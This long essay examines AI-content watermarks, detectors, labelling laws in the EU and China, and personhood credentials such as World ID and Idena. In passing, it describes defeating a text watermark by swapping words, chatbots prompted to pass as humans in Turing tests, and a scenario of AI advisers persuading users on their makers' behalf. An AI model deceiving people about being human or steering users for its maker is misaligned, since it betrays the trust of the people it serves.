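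Text has no pixels in which to hide a watermark, so a text watermark relies on the choice of words. In a simple version, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the AI system picks more often from one half. The division changes from word to word. A person writing 200 words without the key would pick from the favoured half about 100 times, give or take 7. A passage with 130 favoured words is very unlikely to occur by chance.

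OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain on 5 October 2026, starting with ChatGPT users in the European Union. Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, a Romanian news report, gives the company's test results. With the detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked passages, it found the watermark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) and 95% of passages of 400, in subjects such as psychology. It did much worse in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to phrase an answer. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

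OpenAI is letting only approved researchers and expert organisations use the detector at first. It cited the watermark's limitations as one reason, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. This makes it harder for schools to misuse the tool, but a student accused on the basis of the watermark could not run the test herself. Opening the detector to everyone would let her check, but would also let a cheat keep swapping words until the watermark disappeared. Anyone who holds the secret key to this kind of watermark could also plant it in text that a person wrote.

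### Detectors that guess

Statistical detectors need no cooperation from the company that made the AI system. Developers train a detector on many human and machine-made texts, and it estimates which group a new text resembles. The company selling the detector usually chooses how strongly a text must resemble the machine-made group before the detector flags it.

In 2023, researchers at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, probably because the essays used simpler and more predictable words. Some detectors have improved a great deal since. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on many kinds of writing. The best, Pangram, almost never flagged human writing or missed machine-made text. It was also the only one to keep false accusations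 below 1 in 200 without missing much more machine-made text. The free detector did much worse. These results apply to the AI models and kinds of writing in the test, and newer models may be harder to detect.

When few people cheat, even a good detector can flag more innocent people than cheaters. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of machine-written work and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. If 1,000 students cheated, the detector flags 900 of them and 90 honest students, so about 9% of those flagged are innocent. If only 100 cheated, it flags 90 of them and 99 honest students, so more than half of those flagged are innocent.

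The mistake harms those students, but usually not the company that sold the detector. In October 2025 Australia's ABC reported that staff at the Australian Catholic University had accused students of using AI, and that some had to hand over their notes and internet search histories to defend themselves. The university dismissed about a quarter of the cases after investigating, and it had stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. A final-year nursing student waited six months to clear her name, and results were missing from her transcript while she applied for jobs.

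### Europe's rule for evidently fictional works

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generative AI must put a machine-readable mark on its output, unless the system only helps with standard editing. Providers whose systems were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). People and organisations that use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video realistic enough to pass as genuine. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person, such as a newspaper editor, has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

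The disclosure rule for deepfakes is lighter if the work is "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous". The maker must still disclose that the work contains AI-made material, but in a way that does not spoil it. A television drama with an AI-generated prime minister could put a notice in the credits instead of over her scenes.

This leaves open to whom the fiction must be evident. Viewers of a comedy programme know that a clip of the prime minister juggling kittens is a joke. If someone reposts 20 seconds of it without the programme's name, some people won't, especially if the joke is less obvious. The programme's maker first decides how to label it. A national regulator may disagree and fine the maker, who can then go to court. The regulator's power is much narrower than that of the Soviet court that treated Sinyavsky's and Daniel's characters as evidence of the writers'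 intentions. A European regulator that misreads a satire can punish its maker only for a missing or inadequate notice, unless the work breaks another law.

A code of practice gives more detailed instructions. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026. Companies don't have to sign it, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). A company that marks its output differently may have to persuade a regulator that its method is good enough, so the code can have considerable influence despite being voluntary.

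### China's labels for content without a label

China's rules give platforms more of the responsibility. Four government agencies issued the Measures for labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. AI services must add hidden labels to a file's metadata (information stored alongside its content) and, in many cases, visible labels too. App stores must check that AI apps comply. Users must also declare AI-made material when they post it, whereas the European duty to disclose does not cover people using AI for personal purposes.

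Platforms then have to classify what people upload, as Inside Privacy and ocpl, in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, describe:

| What the platform finds | Label the public sees |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | Suspected AI-generated |

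In the last case, the platform may be relying on a detector's guess, which can be wrong. It must also write its classification into the file's metadata. If another site later relies on that metadata without checking again, a genuine video could keep the mistaken label as it moves from site to site.

Unlike Article 50, the Measures have no lighter rule for fiction. They forbid tampering with labels, which helps stop forgers but could also make it risky for someone to remove a wrong label from her own work. A user may ask an AI service for a copy without a visible label, but the service must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

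The regulator says the Measures are meant to promote the healthy development of AI and protect the public, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. An official could also use them to discredit a genuine video of a protest without banning it, though no one has documented such misuse. China's government can already order platforms to remove such videos, so it may have little need for a subtler method.

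### What an accurate label leaves open

Marta's post about the closed ward could have contained any of these pictures:

| | Accurate | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **Taken with a camera** | The locked door of her ward | A locked door at another hospital, posted as hers |
| **Made by a machine** | A chart of the ward's real opening hours | Patients queuing outside a ward that is open |

Even a label that is never wrong shows only which row a picture belongs in, and readers have to work out the column for themselves. C2PA's explainer warns that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Still, if the photo of the other hospital's door carries a signed record of when and where someone took it, a reader may discover the deception. But a reader who takes a verified badge to mean that the caption is true would be easier to fool than one who saw no badge.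 OpenAI similarly warns that its text watermark does not measure accuracy, identify the user or show how much work a person put in, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*.

Fiction does not fit in the table because it depends on how an author presents a work, which a record of pixels and editing tools cannot show. An AI-made picture of a dragon in the emergency ward, for example, misleads nobody if it illustrates a children's story.

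### The liar's dividend

People who know that machines can fake anything have a reason to doubt real evidence. Liars can exploit that doubt, an advantage that the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at one of her rallies in Michigan. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had filmed it, so journalists could quickly show that he was wrong. Someone with the only recording of an event would find it much harder to show that the recording was real.

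*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured how well such denials work. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about real political scandals and fictional responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. This tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became widely available, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

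A classification authority could make the problem worse. A politician who calls a genuine recording fake is obviously defending himself, but a neutral-looking label from an official body might persuade people who wouldn't believe him. The warning-label experiments described earlier suggest that mistaken warnings lower trust in accurate content.

Signed records can help the person who made a recording. C2PA gives the example of someone who films police violence at a protest and sends the footage to a human rights organisation. The organisation removes the details that could identify her, and the signed record still helps to show that the footage is genuine. But many witnesses have phones that don't sign recordings. If signed footage becomes normal, a police chief could dismiss their footage because it is unsigned.

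### Common standards and small publishers

Without common standards, checking a picture can mean trying one company's tool after another. Until October 2026, Google's Gemini chatbot could recognise only watermarks from Google's AI tools, and OpenAI's checking site could recognise only those from OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*. Meta's experimental checker still covers only its latest image models. A shared format lets one program check files from many companies, and because C2PA publishes its specification, outsiders can write that program. Private formats would leave readers more dependent on what each company tells them.

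Critics worry about who gets left out. imgkey argues that C2PA's specification is open but access to trusted status is restricted, and that the trust list is where "technical neutrality gives way to political choice". A large camera company can easily afford lawyers and security engineers, but a small publisher that writes its own software may not be able to, and an anonymous publisher may not want to sign a legal agreement.

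C2PA is open to most authors because the specification is free to use and does not require a creator's name. The signature normally belongs to the camera or program, not the person using it, so an anonymous blogger with an approved phone app can sign photographs just as a newspaper can. People who make the tools face more difficulty. SSL.com, a certification authority on C2PA's list, offers a free certificate, but only for products that have passed the conformance programme, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. Volunteers who develop a free photo editor would have to prepare the documents and keep a signing key secret, which is awkward when anyone may copy and change their program.

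How much this matters depends on what websites do with the records. When asked whether people should distrust media without them, C2PA answers "Maybe", and says it does not intend to create a two-tier system. If a site only displays the records, an unsigned photograph loses only the trust of some readers. If large sites hid unsigned photographs, C2PA's list would begin to work like a licence to publish, even if C2PA didn't intend it to. The European and Chinese rules don't require this, because their labels are for machine-made content. A rule that made people prove they had taken a photograph themselves would burden everyone with a camera, including the witnesses least able to provide that proof.

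## Who decides which accounts belong to real people?

Checking whether an account belongs to a real person is a separate job from labelling photographs, because a label does not show who posted the image. For years websites checked accounts cheaply, by asking visitors to read distorted letters or type in a code sent to their phones. Whether they need stronger checks depends partly on how well people can still recognise a machine.

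### Can people tell a machine from a person?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether a judge could tell it from a person in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each participant talk to a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instruction, 56% of the time, which could have been chance.

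*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that restricted chats of this kind hide a machine's weaknesses, and that careful prompting tests its skill at deception. These objections matter when judging whether machines think, but they matter less to a website, because anyone running fake accounts can use the same prompts and many online exchanges last less than five minutes.

Groups of invented people can be convincing too. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to distinguish human conversations from ones generated by AI models. They did worse with Llama 3's conversations than with GPT-4o's, and longer conversations were not significantly easier to judge. People can run Llama 3 on their own computers, where no company monitors for misuse.

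Listeners do better with speech, but they also mistake real people for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. They recognised 84% of the conversations with a machine, but wrongly heard a machine in about 30% of those between two people. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45% correct. All these tests used systems from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to recognise.

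The cheap checks are also failing. Adler and colleagues note that AI systems can solve the puzzles meant to keep them out, and a bot's operator can pay a human a fraction of a cent to solve one. Fraudsters can rent phone numbers and fake a selfie with a driving licence. In 2017 bots sent nearly 18 million comments to a US public consultation on internet regulation, using far cruder tools than are available now. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which every other participant was a deepfake, according to *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents* in The Indian Express.

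### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues base their proposal on two things AI systems can't do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break strong cryptography. Suppose Marta, the nurse from the invented case, wants a personhood credential. One way to build the system goes like this:

1. **Enrolment.** Marta gives an issuer evidence that ties her to the physical world, such as a passport, an iris scan or the word of people the issuer already trusts.
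2. **Uniqueness check.** The issuer makes sure it has not given her a credential before. It can record that somebody has used her passport number without recording which credential went with it.
3. **Issue.** Marta creates a pair of linked keys. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid ones, and the secret key stays with her.
4. **Proof.** When a website asks whether she is a person, her phone proves that it holds a secret key matching some public key on the list, without showing which.
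5. **Limit.** The phone also sends a code that lets the website count how often she has signed up.
6. **Expiry and revocation.** The credential runs out after a set time, or the issuer cancels it if she loses it.

Step 4 uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the list holds ten million keys, the website learns only that its visitor is one of ten million people.

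The code in step 5 comes from a hash, the same kind of calculation a camera uses to sign a photograph. If *s* is Marta's secret key, her code at a forum is H(*s*, forum) and her code at a bank is H(*s*, bank). The forum gets the same code every time she comes back, so it can refuse her a second account or keep her out after a ban. Nobody can work backwards from a code to the key, and the two codes look unrelated, so the forum and the bank can't use them to discover that they share a customer, even if they compare records with the issuer. They may still recognise her by other means, such as her browser details.

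The last step is the hardest to design. An issuer that keeps no link between Marta and her key protects her privacy, but if she loses her phone, it cannot tell which key to cancel. It could give her backup codes, keep an encrypted link, or make every credential expire quickly so that a lost one soon stops working. Keeping a link also gives the issuer more power over her, because it can cancel her credential whenever a minister asks. Even without a link, it can refuse to renew her credential.

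A credential does not show who is typing. Marta could hand her account to an AI program, and the website might not detect it. The credential limits the damage because she has only one account to hand over.

### One issuer, several issuers or no limit

Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving at most one credential to each person. If people could get as many credentials as they liked, one person could still pose as a crowd. Limiting everyone to one credential from a single issuer would make fraud much harder, but anyone who objected to that issuer's methods would have to accept them or go without a credential.

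| | Accounts a person can open, if a website allows one per credential | What issuers must store | What a refused person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No limit** | As many as he likes | Almost nothing | Easily get one elsewhere |
| **One issuer, one credential** | One | A record covering everybody | Only ask the same issuer again |
| **Several issuers, one credential from each** | One for each issuer the website accepts | A record covering its own users | Apply to another issuer |

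A spammer who wants 1,000 accounts on a website that accepts three issuers can open three with his own credentials, but must buy or steal the other 997. Honest people will want a high price, since they would be giving up something they can't easily replace. Having several issuers also helps someone who has lost a credential, because she can use another while she waits for a replacement.

This compromise depends on which issuers websites accept. Five issuers offer little choice if the largest social networks recognise only one of them, and websites have a reason to recognise few, since each extra issuer lets a cheat open another account. Adler and colleagues suggest accepting issuers whose members barely overlap, such as two states that each certify only their own residents. Issuers could also compare records to catch duplicates, but someone who chose one issuer to avoid another might end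 up in both sets of records. Adler and colleagues do not claim to have solved this, and they disagree among themselves about which kind of evidence issuers should rely on.

### What issuers and websites could do with this power

The same researchers warn that credentials could concentrate power in a few institutions, especially issuers and the largest service providers. An issuer may be able to choose which websites can use its credentials, as the Indian authority behind Aadhaar does with private firms. Issuers and websites might choose their partners for commercial reasons rather than to benefit users. Credentials also make bans much harder to evade, which gives a website more power to enforce a controversial rule or to exclude someone who broke a rule by accident.

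A hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents, for example by restricting the equipment needed to enrol. Adler and colleagues expect that readers may discount posts from people without credentials, or even call them disinformation.

Making credentials voluntary may not prevent this. Economists have long argued that when people can easily prove something in their favour, those with the strongest evidence do so first, and others grow suspicious of everyone who doesn't. Those with the next strongest evidence then have a reason to prove it too, and so on until people assume the worst of anyone who offers no proof. Adler and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents whose owners refuse to verify them, but people without a credential could come under the same pressure.

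An issuer could also invent people. Adler and colleagues mention that issuers might create fraudulent credentials for their own purposes. An issuer that secretly added 100,000 keys to its list could supply a government with 100,000 fake supporters who pass every check. The privacy that protects Marta would also hide them, since a proof reveals nothing about its holder. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the number of valid keys with evidence of how many people had enrolled.

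The paper suggests independent audits, published code, a right to leave the system, and perhaps a governing body with many members, like the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. It also notes that credentials exclude fewer people if websites ask for them only for extra features. The paper offers these as ideas for further work and does not test them.

### Idena's puppeteers

One response to the danger of a powerful issuer is to have no issuer. Idena, launched in August 2019, tried this. It is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep together with no central office in charge. Its founders wanted each person to have one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, follows the project up to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman own its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its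 failures.

Idena verified people with puzzles instead of documents or body scans. Every one to three weeks, all its users logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle, made by other users, showed a series of photos in two orders, only one of which told a sensible story. Since everyone had to solve the puzzles at once, even an unusually quick person could maintain only two or three accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that bots failed to create fake accounts during the period, but caution that newer AI models might succeed.

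Idena also tried to stop people from selling their accounts by locking away 20% of whatever an account earned. The holder of the secret key could withdraw this money at any time, but doing so destroyed the account's verified status. A seller could therefore take the buyer's payment, withdraw the locked money and leave the buyer with nothing. This worked, and few people bought accounts outright.

Operators whom the researchers call puppeteers paid people to keep coming back. The participants solved the puzzles themselves, gave the operator access to their keys, and received at most a share of the rewards. The rewards were $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work every few weeks. Puppeteers controlled most groups of accounts. Some groups were cooperative, but outsiders found it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

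By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6% of the distinct entities in the network, controlled at least about 40% of the accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards. Because every account had a vote, a few people were on their way to running the system.

Every puppet was a real, unique person who was controlled through payment after verification, so neither a better test of humanity nor more issuers would have helped. The researchers link the puppeteering to Idena's rewards, so the result may not carry over fully to systems that pay nothing. But even in those systems, if verified accounts became valuable for advertising or political campaigns, someone could pay people to lend theirs.

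### World's iris scans

The best-known private system is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman co-founded while also running OpenAI. Its main developer is Tools for Humanity. To join, a person looks into an Orb, a metal ball about the size of a football that photographs the face and irises. Software turns the iris pattern into a code and compares it with the codes of earlier users, so that one person can't enrol twice. World has often paid people in its own digital currency to join. In Spain the reward was worth about €80, according to El País' *World paraliza de nuevo su actividad de escaneado de iris en España* (2026).

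The figures for World's size come from the company itself. Adler and colleagues cite its announcement of 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. In March 2026 the company said it had verified nearly 18 million people in more than 160 countries, and in October it said more than 18 million, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026). Growth seems to have slowed. World says people have used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each.

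In 2026 World moved from giving people tokens to selling verification to businesses. Its Zoom feature became generally available in October. Biometric Update's *Zoom opens beta for World ID deepfake verification in enterprise meetings* describes how it works. A user who has already visited an Orb takes a selfie, and software on the user's device compares it with the enrolment record and the live video. If they match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on the user's picture. Zoom says it never receives the biometric data. The badge leaves the other participants to decide whom to trust, but a host can also switch on a waiting room that admits only people who pass.

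The Zoom check also does more than a personhood credential is supposed to. It lets an employer confirm that the person on the call is the one who enrolled, whereas Adler and colleagues' credential shows only that a real person is there. An employer about to approve a large payment needs the stronger check, but a discussion forum that used it would learn more about its users than necessary.

World also launched a version for banks and other financial firms in October. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, says large financial companies including Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting the technology. The Block more cautiously describes these firms as "design partners" exploring it, and notes that World did not name a bank using the product.

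A third product lets people pass their proofs to AI agents, which present them to a website or bank to show that a verified person stands behind the agent. Adler and colleagues propose something similar, so that a website could suspend the owner of a misbehaving agent without knowing the owner's name. This approach implies that a machine may run an account on someone's behalf as long as a verified person backs it. If banks and shops adopted this rule, people without a credential could lose the use of an AI assistant as well as their own access.

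### Does splitting the data split the power?

World says collecting data does not give it power. After a scan, it encrypts the iris code, splits it into pieces and deletes the original. The pieces go to databases owned by third parties, including the University of California, Berkeley and a German university, according to Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*. No single holder can read a code. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable".

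This would help against a thief or a curious employee. But World's system does not split some other powers in the same way. Somebody still decides which scanners count, what evidence of a duplicate is good enough and how a person wrongly refused can complain. A government could pressure the people who make those decisions, and it would not need to read any iris codes to do so.

Outsiders also have to trust the Orb itself. Adler and colleagues note that World has published the device's designs, which makes it easier to inspect and might let others build it, but that this does not fully settle whether a particular machine has a hidden flaw. Ohlhaver and colleagues quote a white paper in which World itself expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs. Those attackers could then create identities for people who do not exist.

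Matt Moynahan, who heads the security company GetReal and so is not a neutral observer, has a different complaint. He argues that World built its network to give consumers cryptocurrency, and that businesses should not use it to verify people in their boardrooms. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* also reports World's reply that an upgraded version no longer ties a World ID to one device or app, and lets people replace stolen keys and recover lost accounts. These changes address concerns about lost phones better than concerns about who is in charge.

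### Regulators and the supply of issuers

Governments have shown they can stop a private issuer. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to halt in March 2024, after complaints that it gave people too little information, had scanned children and did not let users withdraw their consent. World had already scanned the irises of about 400,000 people in Spain. The company appealed, and the National Court sided with the agency.

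In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator, which supervises World in Europe, found that the company had broken EU data protection law. It ordered World to delete iris codes it had stored without adequate security and to let people have their data erased. World appealed, arguing that the decision concerned methods it had already dropped. It also asked the courts whether its new method makes the data anonymous, since the law does not cover anonymous data.

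The right to erasure conflicts with the uniqueness check. World must keep some trace of a person's iris to recognise her if she comes back for a second credential, so it cannot both run the check and erase her data completely. An iris also lasts for life, so a person whose iris code leaks cannot change it like a password.

Kenya's data protection office ruled that people who received tokens for their scans had not given their data voluntarily, and later confirmed that the company had deleted the data it had collected in Kenya, according to Biometric Update's *World's iris biometrics scans launch in one country, undone in another*. Idena's experience gives another reason to worry about payment, since people who enrol for money may be the easiest to hire as puppets.

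World returned to Spain on 12 February 2026 with a shop in Barcelona. The agency warned the company that it had to justify the need for the scans, and World suspended the relaunch on 16 February, according to El Periódico's *World, la empresa que escanea el iris, frena su actividad en España* (2026). The agency also fined another private issuer, Yoti, €950,000. Yoti then decided to halt its digital identity app in Spain on 10 September, though an appeal could bring the app back, according to *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026).

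These cases show that private issuers do not have the final say where independent regulators and courts can overrule them. But each issuer that leaves a country reduces the choice that Adler and colleagues' argument depends on. If strict privacy rules removed every private issuer and exempted the government's own, the country would be left with a single issuer, even though nobody had planned it.

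### China's network identity service

In China, the state runs the national service that issues online identities. Six government departments, including the police ministry and the internet regulator, wrote its rules, which took effect on 15 July 2025. A national platform checks a person's identity card against official population data. It then gives the person a string of letters and numbers, and an online credential, to use instead of a name and identity number.

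The service has a privacy benefit. Many Chinese websites must already register users under their real names, so each one collects identity details that it might leak or sell. Under the new rules, a website that accepts the credential normally may not also ask the user for those details. Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* (2025) reports that the service is officially voluntary, and that websites may not treat people worse for proving their identity another way. It also reports that critics feared the scheme would become compulsory and increase surveillance, and that censors removed such comments in 2024.

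The Chinese credential hides people's identities from websites, but the platform uses their legal identities to issue it. In Adler and colleagues' design, even the issuer cannot track what a person does with a credential, whereas users of the Chinese service have to rely on the state to limit itself. The state also writes the rules for the websites, so the issuer and the service providers, which are separate in Adler and colleagues' design, answer to the same authority. China has no regulator like Spain's that is independent of the state.

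Few people had signed up when the rules were published. People's Daily Online's *6 million cyberspace IDs granted in China* (2025), an official report from that May, states that 6 million people had activated an identity and that the service had carried out 12.5 million checks, about two per person. ECNS's *China's internet users reach 1.125 billion, penetration rate tops 80%* (2026) gives the number of internet users at the end of 2025 as 1.125 billion, of whom 6 million would be about 1 in 190. The number of sign-ups may have grown considerably since May.

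The government's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for wider use of the service and for standards on identifying AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that, in a separate project, eleven state bodies have issued rules for a "distributed" digital identity. The rules take effect on 1 March 2027. These identities will run on a national blockchain, and users will manage their own credentials.

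China's draft framework of June 2026 is "distributed" in its technology. It would spread the records over many computers but would not change who holds authority. An organisation authorised by the internet regulator would operate the blockchain, and each user would receive a certificate tied to a real name, according to Biometric Update's *China seeks feedback on state-backed decentralized digital identity framework*. Idena had no central authority, but power still gathered in private hands.

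### Half a per cent of a billion

No proof-of-human system is known to have reached a billion people yet, so these figures are hypothetical. If one issuer served a billion internet users and wrongly refused 0.5% of them, that would be 5 million people, about the population of Ireland. If they all appealed, an office that settled 1,000 cases every day would need almost 14 years to finish.

Suppose there are two issuers, and every website accepts both. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 in 40,000 people is wrongly refused by both (0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025), which is 25,000 people in a billion. But their mistakes would probably be related. A refugee without a passport fails every check based on passports, and someone whose eyes are badly damaged may fail every iris scan. If the second issuer also refuses half of the people refused by the first, 2.5 million people would still be refused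 by both.

| Arrangement | People affected, out of a billion |
|---|---|
| One issuer | 5 million shut out |
| Two issuers with unrelated mistakes | 25,000 shut out |
| Two issuers, with half of those refused by one also refused by the other | 2.5 million shut out |
| One issuer, with a yearly renewal for ten years | About 49 million refused at least once |

The last row assumes that each renewal carries an independent 0.5% risk (1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049). Short expiry dates protect people against stolen credentials and let an issuer store less data about them, but they require everyone to pass the test more often.

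The uniqueness check also gets harder as the system grows, because each newcomer has to differ from everybody already enrolled. Suppose a scanner mistakes one person's iris for another's once in a trillion comparisons. With 18 million people on file, a newcomer has about 1 chance in 55,000 of a false match. With a billion on file and the same scanner, the chance is about 1 in 1,000. The issuer could loosen the test so that fewer honest people fail, but then more cheats would enrol twice.

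An issuer may know how many people it refused but not how many of them were honest, because its records look the same for a wrongly refused person and a caught cheat. It could estimate the number by rechecking a random sample of refusals in person, and an outside auditor could do the same if the issuer allowed it. Either would need to reach the people in the sample, some of whom might have no working account to reply from.

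## Could one institution come to hold all of these powers?

An issuer of personhood credentials can shut people out of websites, but it does not rule on whether their posts are true. Singapore's ministers can declare a post false, but they do not run the detectors that label pictures as machine-made. One institution would hold all of these powers only if somebody combined them. A company might do so by selling products so convenient that people stop looking elsewhere, and a government by passing laws.

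### How people could lose track of events

Either route would be easier if most people failed to notice or could not agree on a response, a danger that 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference. Rose Hadshar describes four possible causes. Companies and governments may keep their AI work secret, sometimes because they can't describe a system's abilities without leaking sensitive information. AI may change the world so fast that only people with the best systems can keep up. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies behind them, whether those companies planned it or never checked. And the owners of the strongest systems could run persuasion campaigns, for example by offering each member of Congress tailored arguments and help with re-election.

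The biased adviser comes closest to a classification authority. In Hadshar's invented scenario, two American AI companies plan a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power behind the country's AI. Most of the AI advisers that people consult about the merger run on one of the two companies' models, and they argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Critics could still publish, but their articles would have to compete with advice that people already trusted.

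Hadshar worries more about interference combined with great wealth or a seizure of power than about interference alone. A rich company can buy influence over information, and confused citizens are less able to stop it from growing richer. She also acknowledges that people may already be quite good at resisting persuasion.

Trust lock-in could make a biased adviser hard to replace. Forethought points out that someone could design a tool to look neutral while pushing an agenda, and it considers lock-in the main danger for tools that track misinformation. Building a good one now takes editorial judgement and expert knowledge, and responsible organisations tend to have more of both. As AI systems take over the development work, computing power will matter more, and a propagandist can buy that as easily as a newspaper can.

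Forethought also describes epistemic power concentration, in which whoever has the best tools for understanding the world uses them to get richer or win elections, and so stays ahead. For example, an investment firm with the best forecasts could earn more, buy more computing power and improve its forecasts further. These ideas come from a small group of people, since Hadshar is also a researcher at Forethought, according to 80,000 Hours. Both organisations support the ideas with arguments and scenarios rather than measurements.

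### One answer in place of many sources

Someone who looks up Marta's hospital on a traditional search engine might see the old timetable, the local newspaper's report and Marta's own post, and notice that they disagree. An AI assistant might just answer that the ward is open all night. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that AI can combine searching, filtering, summarising and presenting into one step, which leaves people fewer chances to notice an error. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of recent US news articles, so an assistant may also be summarising text that AI wrote.

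No company is the only source of answers. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and Google said that more than 650 million used its Gemini app every month. The figures are a year old and the companies count users differently, so they cannot be used to work out market shares, but they show that there were at least two very large suppliers.

Some companies and their leaders already have a part in all three kinds of classification:

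| | Answers questions | Identifies machine-made work | Checks for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Search and Gemini | SynthID watermarks and detector | reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to keep out bots |
| **Companies that Sam Altman runs or co-founded** | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | textGrain and an image checker (OpenAI) | World ID (Tools for Humanity) |
| **Elon Musk's companies** | Grok and Grokipedia | X's labels for manipulated media | X's decisions about which accounts are bots |

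None of them has the final say on any of the three questions. A website can replace reCAPTCHA with a rival's test, and a reader can check Grokipedia against another encyclopedia. Altman is chief executive of OpenAI and chairman of Tools for Humanity, but the two companies have different investors and products. His two roles would matter much more if ChatGPT, or websites that depend on OpenAI, accepted only World's credential. As far as is publicly known, neither does.

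A company could combine these powers without forcing anyone. Suppose one company runs the most popular AI assistant and also sells a watermark and a test that checks whether a user is human. Its engineers set the assistant to give less weight to pictures without a record of their origin and to accounts that have not passed the test, because these are more likely to be fake. Website owners then adopt the company's products so that the assistant will keep mentioning them. Within a few years, someone whom the test wrongly rejects can still publish, but her work no longer appears in the answers that most people read.

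### A new owner for the encyclopedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he described as politically biased. xAI's Grok models write the articles and choose the sources. Readers can suggest corrections for review but cannot edit the articles themselves. On Wikipedia, anyone can edit most articles and see who made earlier changes.

*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with the Grokipedia articles on the same subjects, using an AI model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types of source. About 27% of Wikipedia's citations were to academic work and 43.5% were to news reporting, compared with about 10% and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Material from ordinary internet users, such as posts and personal blogs, made up 4.9 times as large a share of Grokipedia's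 citations as of Wikipedia's, and publications from campaign groups and think tanks made up 2.7 times as large a share. Grokipedia gave 21.8 sources per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 34.0.

The sorting was imperfect. A second AI model agreed with the first on 82% of a sample, and where the models disagreed, the human checkers often disagreed too. Still, the comparison shows that when a company's model replaces volunteers, different institutions end up backing the claims that readers see, and readers cannot object to the choice in an open debate. It does not show that Musk or his staff picked the sources. Nor does it show which encyclopedia is more often right, because the categories describe kinds of source, not their accuracy.

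### Where China's powers meet and where they stay apart

China's government already has rules on AI answers, labels and online identities. Measures issued in 2023 require companies that offer public chatbots to pass a security assessment, register their algorithms and prevent their models from producing illegal content, including anything that harms the nation's image. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with the internet regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The regulator audits the models and can fine or close the companies, so the companies' own staff do most of the censoring.

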